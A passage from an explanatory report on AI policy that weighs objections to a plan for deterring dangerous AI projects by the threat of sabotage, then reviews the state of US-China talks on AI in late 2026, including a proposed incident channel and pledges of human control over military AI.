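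The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a destroyed data centre is a small penalty compared with the prize, so sabotage has to be nearly certain to work before the threat of it deters a state. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from success and lose 1 unit in ruined equipment from sabotage. It gains on average by trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 91 per cent (10 ÷ 11). If its rival would instead answer with nuclear weapons, causing a loss of 1,000 units, a 1 per cent chance is enough to deter it (10 ÷ 1,010).

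Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised related objections in 2025. They argued that the plan resembles preventive attack more than nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. A government would have to judge from outside how far a rival's project had progressed, and strike before it was too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly doubted that states could see one another's progress or agree on which step should trigger sabotage.

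Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that rivals could make the limits clearer by talking to each other, and that the alternatives looked worse. Talking would help, but it would also move the plan towards an agreement. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues already combines deterrence with an agreement. It would let each party attack a dangerous project and would try to define when it may do so. Without such definitions, each government must decide alone, under time pressure, whether a large new data centre is a commercial investment or a threat to its existence.

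### Where the American-Chinese dialogue stands

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, though about much less than a treaty. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

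*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which differ slightly in wording. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while the Chinese text called it AI and placed the exchange in November.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects for the November US-China talks on AI: a common way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider discussion in which more countries would be heard. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

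Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying more generally that AI should remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be.

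The exchange due by November was set for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place. In December, Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

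A US-China AI incident channel could make sabotage or misunderstanding less likely to start a crisis, but it would need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

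Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far limits anyone's AI, lets an outsider decide anything, or places duties on other countries. This avoids the two old objections but gives neither government much assurance. The United States announced its new chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so it was tightening a coalition against China while discussing shared risks with it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before that meeting, thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
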